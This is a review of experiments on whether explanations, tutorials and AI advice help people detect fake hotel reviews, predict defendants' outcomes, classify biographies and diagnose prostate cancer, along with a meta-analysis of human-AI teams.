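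They derived highlights from BERT in two ways. One used attention, the numbers that determine how strongly the network uses each word as it processes the text. These numbers are never negative, so the highlights were unsigned. The other used LIME, which fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated one around a single case. The linear model gives each word a positive or negative weight, so the highlights can be signed. Participants saw highlights from the SVM, BERT with attention or BERT with LIME, with or without a tutorial of spaced-repetition examples, and none of them saw a predicted label.

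People did best with the SVM's highlights, followed by BERT with LIME and then BERT with attention, and all these differences were significant (p < 0.001). Training also helped with every kind of highlight. This is more direct evidence for the tutorials than the second experiment, in which everyone had training. Even with training and the SVM's highlights, accuracy was only about 70%.

Lai and colleagues conclude that explanations from simple models are more useful to people. Part of the reason may be that the SVM's highlights reveal its prediction more reliably, because they come from the same weights that produce the prediction, while LIME's highlights come from an approximation of BERT. Some of BERT's accuracy may also come from combinations of words, which highlights on single words can't convey. Participants never saw the models' predicted labels, so BERT's extra accuracy could only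 help them through the highlights, and a display that included the labels might favour BERT.

The comparison between LIME and attention doesn't establish that LIME picks more informative words. Only one of the two sets of highlights was signed, and the second experiment had already shown how much the signs matter.

### Teaching combinations of words

Lai and colleagues attribute the limited gains partly to tutorials that didn't explain why a word matters. They propose asking people for their theories and testing them on the model, or letting people edit a review and see how the prediction changes.

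Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used patterns that can span several words, such as "my" closely followed by "I". Their method treats the patterns as arguments that support or attack one another. For example, in "nothing better", the positive word "better" counts for less because "nothing" comes before it. They compared two versions of these explanations with a plain list of patterns and with highlighted words from an SVM.

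Their 100 participants judged ten hotel reviews, took a tutorial with ten others, and then judged the first ten twice more, the second time with the explanations but not the predictions. Averaged over the four kinds of explanation, accuracy was 55% both before and after the tutorial, and 66% when the explanations were shown. The tutorial alone had no significant effect, and no kind of explanation did significantly better than another. Each group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the results give little evidence that people retained much from ten examples.

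Participants still invented their own reasons. One thought that reviews repeated the word "Chicago" so that search engines would pick them up. That is a reasonable theory about spam, but the fake reviews in this dataset came from crowdworkers who were imagining a hotel stay, not trying to attract search traffic.

### Asking people to correct the model

In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju instead had some participants practise finding faults in the model, hoping they would learn when to rely on it. The 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews, first alone and then with advice and BERT-LIME highlights, and could also consult the 2020 guidelines. Three of the four groups then did a debugging exercise with eight reviews. They corrected the colours of the highlights, said whether the advice was right and got feedback. The control group treated the eight reviews as ordinary cases.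 Everyone then judged ten more reviews.

In the debugging groups, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When participants were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to it 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. They also became slightly less likely to stick to a correct answer when the advice was wrong. These changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the debugging and control groups, so the exercise may not have caused the decline. But it did not produce the improvement that He and colleagues had predicted.

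The selection of reviews may have made matters worse. The advice was wrong in half of the debugging cases but in only a fifth of the cases that people judged before and after debugging. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. The 2020 tutorials had the opposite problem, because the model made no mistakes in them.

The feedback may also have taught people to ignore useful cues. The researchers used the guidelines to decide which colours were right. In one case, they told participants that "hotel" and "I" were neutral in context, although the model had marked them as deceptive. But both words occur more often in this dataset's deceptive reviews. Correcting a model by human judgment makes sense if the model is supposed to emulate people, but if it has found something people don't know, the correction can remove what they were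 supposed to learn.

### Using language models to explain the cues

Some cues become obvious in context. "Problems", for example, can signal a positive review because people write "no problems". In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) developed methods to detect and explain such puzzling words, and tested the methods with 300 crowdworkers. Nearby words don't explain why "Chicago" is a cue, however.

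In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) used large language models to explain why certain words predict deception. They trained simple classifiers on the Chicago reviews and selected 30 words that were consistently predictive. Four language models then suggested explanations, which resulted in nine patterns. One is that deceptive reviews often use generic terms, such as "hotel", and prominent place or brand names, such as "Chicago" and "Millennium".

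A plausible explanation can be wrong, so Qu and colleagues gave the patterns back to the language models and asked them to classify the reviews. The accuracy of all four models rose by between 2 and 4.5 percentage points. The most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, went from 66.9% without patterns to 69.6% with them. It scored only 59.9% with patterns it had suggested from general knowledge and 62.7% with patterns drawn from 60 sample reviews, both worse than with no patterns. The word weights evidently contained information that the language model did not already have and could not easily find in a few examples.

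The patterns also helped somewhat outside Chicago. Qu and colleagues took classifiers trained on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Accuracy was 74.0% with single words, 71.7% with only the nine patterns and 77.9% with both. The patterns alone did better on F1, a measure that combines how many deceptive reviews a classifier catches with how often the reviews it flags are deceptive. City names were a strong sign of deception in these three cities too, so learning to watch for the name of the hotel's city prepares a reader better than memorising "Chicago".

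These tests can confirm that a pattern exists, but not why it exists. Lai and colleagues think writers of fake reviews name the city because they don't know specific places. Qu and colleagues think fake reviews promote a brand by repeating the hotel's full name. Both explanations predict more mentions of "Chicago", and the pattern would be equally useful to a classifier whichever is correct.

The evidence that learning the patterns helps people is more promising than the evidence for the earlier tutorials. In a study with 220 crowdworkers, those who had learned the patterns were significantly better at detecting deception without assistance than those who had seen only the predictive words. Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who judged reviews with a predicted label, with the highlighted words alone, and with the patterns added. The highlighted words alone confused all eight,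 and many of their guesses about what the words meant were wrong. With the patterns, they reasoned about the writing as a whole, and seven of them accepted some explanations and rejected others. Choosing among explanations looks more like human agency than counting colours does, but we can't tell from eight interviews whether people rejected the right ones.

### Automated hypothesis search

Other researchers use language models to search for the patterns. Tan has continued to work on this problem with Haokun Liu and others. Their *HypoBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes deception detection. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), Sengupta, S I and colleagues used it to test a system called ExperiGen. One AI agent proposes a hypothesis in plain language, and another tests it statistically. The first agent then uses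 the results to revise the hypothesis.

The statistical tests are meant to filter out accidental patterns. In speeches to the US Congress, for example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans because mainly the majority party uses it, and most of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. ExperiGen rejected this hypothesis after accounting for which party held the majority. A tutorial built from word weights alone would have taught people to treat the phrase as a sign of a Republican speaker.

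On deception detection, GPT-4o reached 78% accuracy with ExperiGen's hypotheses, compared with 76% using those from HypoGeniC, a 2024 method by Zhou and colleagues, and 65% with no hypotheses. On test data that differed from the training data, the figures were 85.2%, 77.7% and 69.4%. These gains are larger than those Qu and colleagues obtained, though the models and tests were different. Sengupta and colleagues also had professors assess some of the system's hypotheses, but these were about persuasion in online debates. They did not have people use the hypotheses to spot deceptive reviews.

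## Unfamiliar cases and explanations people can manipulate (2021)

Help from the model made people better at judging hotel reviews, but on average no group matched the model. Liu and colleagues investigated what it would take to reach complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. Hotel reviews were unlikely to show this because unaided people got about 51% right and the model about 87%, so people had little to contribute. The random test split also favoured the model.

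The 2021 experiments therefore contain no deception task. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were closer in accuracy, because Gagan Bansal and colleagues had hypothesized that complementary performance is more likely when the two are about equally accurate. Liu's team also tested people on cases that differed systematically from the model's training data, expecting people to handle these better than the model would.

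Similar accuracy is not enough for a person with a model's help to do better than either alone. Suppose a person judges 56 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, a model judges 54 correctly, and they disagree on 40. Both are right on 35 of the 60 cases where they agree. Where they disagree, the person is right 21 times and the model 19 times. The person scores 56 by always ignoring the model and 54 by always following it. To score 60, the person has to pick the right side in 25 of the 40 disagreements, which takes some ability to tell who is right in each case.

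### Young defendants and short biographies

Two of the three datasets are about defendants. The first, called ICPSR after the archive that distributes it, has records of 40,551 people arrested in the United States between 1990 and 2009. The second, COMPAS, covers 7,214 defendants. It shares its name with the risk-scoring tool in the Loomis case, but Liu and colleagues trained their own model on it. Both datasets give seven attributes per defendant, including age, race, gender and criminal record. The third dataset, BIOS, consists of short online biographies of people in five professions that a classifier often confused: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

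The researchers trained a linear SVM on part of each dataset, leaving out young defendants and very short biographies.

| Dataset | What people predicted | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICPSR | Whether the defendant would be rearrested before trial or miss a court date | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
| COMPAS | Whether the defendant would reoffend within two years | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |
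| BIOS | The person's profession | 281 characters or more | Under 281 characters |

They then drew 180 test cases of each kind for each task. The possible answers were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time for the defendants and 20% for the biographies. The next table compares the accuracy of unaided people and the model on these cases.

| | People, in-distribution | Model, in-distribution | People, out-of-distribution | Model, out-of-distribution |
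| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In ICPSR, the model's lead disappeared only because its performance fell more than people's on the young defendants, by 13.4 points compared with 5.0. In BIOS, the model's lead shrank from 20.6 points to 8.2, and people's improvement accounts for 4.9 points of that 12.4-point drop. Perhaps people improved because a short biography mentions the person's work sooner.

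The ICPSR figures also show that beating the model had become a low standard. A model that is right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, and so is a person who beats it by one percentage point.

### A profile that people could edit

Liu and colleagues also suspected that people had learned little from explanations in the earlier studies because they could only look at them. Their static display showed the predicted label with the important attributes or words in colour. The interactive version added an editable copy of the defendant's profile, so people could drag a slider to make the defendant older, or change the race or type of offence, and see whether the prediction changed. In a biography, they could click on a word to delete it.

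Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a score of +0.3, where a positive score predicts a violation, and that a previous failure to appear in court adds 0.5 to the score. Changing that entry to "no" lowers the score to −0.2, so the model now predicts no violation. The participant has learned that the original prediction depended on the missed court date. But this tests only the model, so the participant can't learn from it whether the missed date helps predict what this defendant will actually do.

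In pilot sessions with 15 students, some ignored the tool unless prompted, while others played with it for so long that the sessions overran. "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," one student said. The researchers added a video showing how to use the tool and a reminder of how often the participant had used it.

The main experiments had six conditions:

| Explanations in the tutorial | Help while judging |
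| --- | --- |
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Each condition had 216 crowdworkers per task, for a total of 3,888 people. Everyone judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. In the tutorials, participants saw five or six examples and then took quizzes on which attributes or words counted for and against the prediction. The group without explanations saw only two examples. No group saw the predicted label without an explanation, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the explanation.

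### People against the model

On in-distribution cases, every group in every task did significantly worse than the model (p < 0.001). On out-of-distribution cases, the model's lead over nearly every group was smaller, but no group significantly outperformed it. All six BIOS groups still did worse. Four ICPSR groups and one COMPAS group did slightly better than the model, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

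One of the four ICPSR groups had no help, so its lead wasn't the result of teamwork. The kind of help people received made no significant difference to their accuracy in either set of defendants. This included the older defendants, where the model was 5.5 to 7.5 points better than unaided people and following it could have made them more accurate. Help did improve accuracy in BIOS, where the groups that saw predictions while judging generally did better than those that didn't.

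### Did people notice the model's mistakes?

Overtrust was lower for young defendants than for older ones in all six ICPSR groups and in three of the COMPAS groups. In BIOS, overtrust did not differ significantly between long and short biographies in any group that had explanations. Liu and colleagues take the ICPSR and COMPAS results as a sign that people are better at recognising the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

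This interpretation doesn't explain why overtrust also fell in three of the ICPSR groups that never saw the model's predictions while judging. These participants couldn't have been rejecting the predictions. For them, "overtrust" just means making the same mistake as the model, which they did less often when the defendant was young. Two of the three COMPAS groups were in the same position. Perhaps long criminal records among older defendants misled both people and the model, and young defendants have had less time to acquire one.

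The ICPSR groups with explanations also agreed less often with the model's correct predictions when the defendant was young, so they gave fewer right answers. In BIOS, by contrast, people mostly agreed with correct predictions more often when the biography was short. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer text makes people confident enough to overrule a model that is right.

People were much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones in BIOS. They agreed with right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, and 30 to 40 points more often in some groups. For the older defendants in ICPSR and COMPAS, they were no more likely to agree with a right prediction than with a wrong one.

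### More useful, according to the users

In ICPSR and COMPAS, people who could manipulate the explanations while judging were significantly more likely to call the help useful than people with static ones, but they were no more accurate and their overtrust was no lower. In ICPSR, the group with interactive explanations throughout had the highest overtrust, though not significantly higher than the static group. Participants in the interactive conditions also took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. In the 2020 study, too, people's ratings had been a poor guide to how well the help worked.

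Liu and colleagues asked participants which three attributes had influenced them most. In ICPSR, those who had used the interactive tool named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than those with static explanations. In COMPAS, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations might reinforce people's biases.

That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from people's own accounts of their reasoning. Race is also one of the three attributes in COMPAS most strongly correlated with reoffending, so using it could make predictions more accurate, however objectionable that would be in court. The tool may have encouraged people to consider race, since it let them change a defendant's race and see how the prediction changed. Liu and colleagues included race and gender to see how people would use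 them, but say that a model in real use should leave them out.

### How much the design explains

Liu and colleagues chose the splits to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible. For ICPSR, they compared three ways of dividing defendants by age and kept the one with the largest drop. They then drew the test cases with five different random seeds and again kept the draw with the largest drop. They wanted a difference big enough to affect people's behaviour, which is a fair reason, but choosing the splits this way makes the smaller gap between people and the model less informative. Even if people's accuracy had stayed the same, the gap would have shrunk by as much as the model's accuracy fell. They acknowledge that the smaller gap alone doesn't show a change in behaviour, so they also looked at agreement.

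In practice, new cases differ from old ones to varying degrees, but these splits leave no overlap between the two. Liu and colleagues reply that cases very close to the training data may not be interesting to study, and that a clear separation is a reasonable first attempt.

A more serious difficulty is that the young defendants' behaviour was harder for people to predict too. Liu and colleagues call this a side effect of the split and leave the question of how common it is to future work. The model's performance may have dropped because it wasn't trained on defendants under 25, but also because their behaviour may be harder to predict from seven attributes. Testing a second model trained on young defendants would have separated these two causes.

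Crowdworkers also stood in for judges. Liu and colleagues concede that judges might do better with the model, but note that crowdworkers beat random guessing and that judges find these predictions hard too. Evidence from real courts gives little reason to expect a large effect. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that the effect of AI tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions is "modest or nonexistent". That finding concerns how much the tools change decisions, not whether they make them more accurate.

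### What 106 experiments found

The failure to outperform the model is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

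When AI alone did better than people alone, combining them gave worse results than AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

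Vaccaro and colleagues list the 2021 paper among studies in which people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. This is a mistake, or at least generous, because Liu and colleagues found no case in which the combination did significantly better than both.

The meta-analysis uses fake hotel reviews as an example of people with AI doing worse than AI alone: AI got 73% right, people with AI 69%, and people alone 55%. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article on the meta-analysis, repeats these figures without naming the experiment. They come from Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), not from Lai and Tan's 2019 study, which used the same Chicago reviews but appeared before the period the meta-analysis covers.

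In that experiment, Cabrera and colleagues decided in advance which of the AI's answers would be wrong, instead of using a trained model. Each participant judged 30 reviews. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, two of five very short ones, and one of five with more than three exclamation marks. That is 22 out of 30, or 73%, although the researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. Because the researchers set the answers themselves, the 73% does not measure how well AI detects fake reviews.

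Each condition had only 25 people. Some saw just the AI's answer, and they were not significantly more accurate than people without help. Others also saw a warning on short and exclamatory reviews that the AI was often wrong about that type. The 69% appears to be this second group's result, because they beat the unaided group by about 14 points. Oddly, they were no better on the reviews with warnings. They gained by following the AI more often on the ordinary reviews, where it was nearly always right.

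Vaccaro and colleagues contrast this with a second task from the same study, identifying birds in photographs. People alone got 81% right, the same kind of fixed AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues mention the third task, classifying satellite images, but leave out its results. On that task, people got about 90% right without help, well above the AI. Help made no significant difference, so people who do better than an AI evidently don't always gain from it.

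### Radiologists

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu, Tan and colleagues had eight practising radiologists look for prostate cancer in MRI scans of 75 patients. Biopsies or surgery had established the right answers. The radiologists first made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone reached 69.3%.

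Participants switched to the AI's answer in only 37 of the 181 cases where they disagreed with it. Detailed counts from Chen and colleagues suggest that they chose these cases fairly well, since the AI was right in 78% of them and in 56% of the cases where participants kept their own answer. Complementary performance requires this kind of case-by-case judgment. But because the AI was still right in more than half of the cases where participants overruled it, overruling it lost them more correct answers than it gained.

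At least a month later, the radiologists saw how accurate they and the AI had been, and then judged 100 patients with the AI's diagnosis shown from the start. They agreed with the AI slightly more often, but on the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% before. In 2019, an accuracy statement had raised crowdworkers' accuracy by almost 13 points. Radiologists have years of training and more reason to trust their own judgment. In the exit surveys, they rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second, although it had outperformed them.

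Larger studies of the same diagnosis also found at most a modest effect from AI help. *AI-assisted vs unassisted identification of prostate cancer in magnetic resonance images* tested 61 readers in 2024. According to Consultant360's summary of the results, *Multinational Study*, AI help raised the share of cancers they detected from 94.3% to 96.8%, and the share of cancer-free patients they correctly cleared from 46.7% to 50.1%. AI alone did better than the readers did, with or without its help. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in diagnostic performance between readings with and without AI.

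Chen and colleagues did find some complementary performance. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, some individual radiologists did better with the AI's help than the AI alone. In the first round, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final diagnoses was 73.3% accurate, significantly better than the AI's 69.3%. But the difference was only three patients (55 correct diagnoses against 52), and few hospitals could have eight specialists read every scan. In the second round, the vote was correct for 75 of the 100 patients and the AI for 76.
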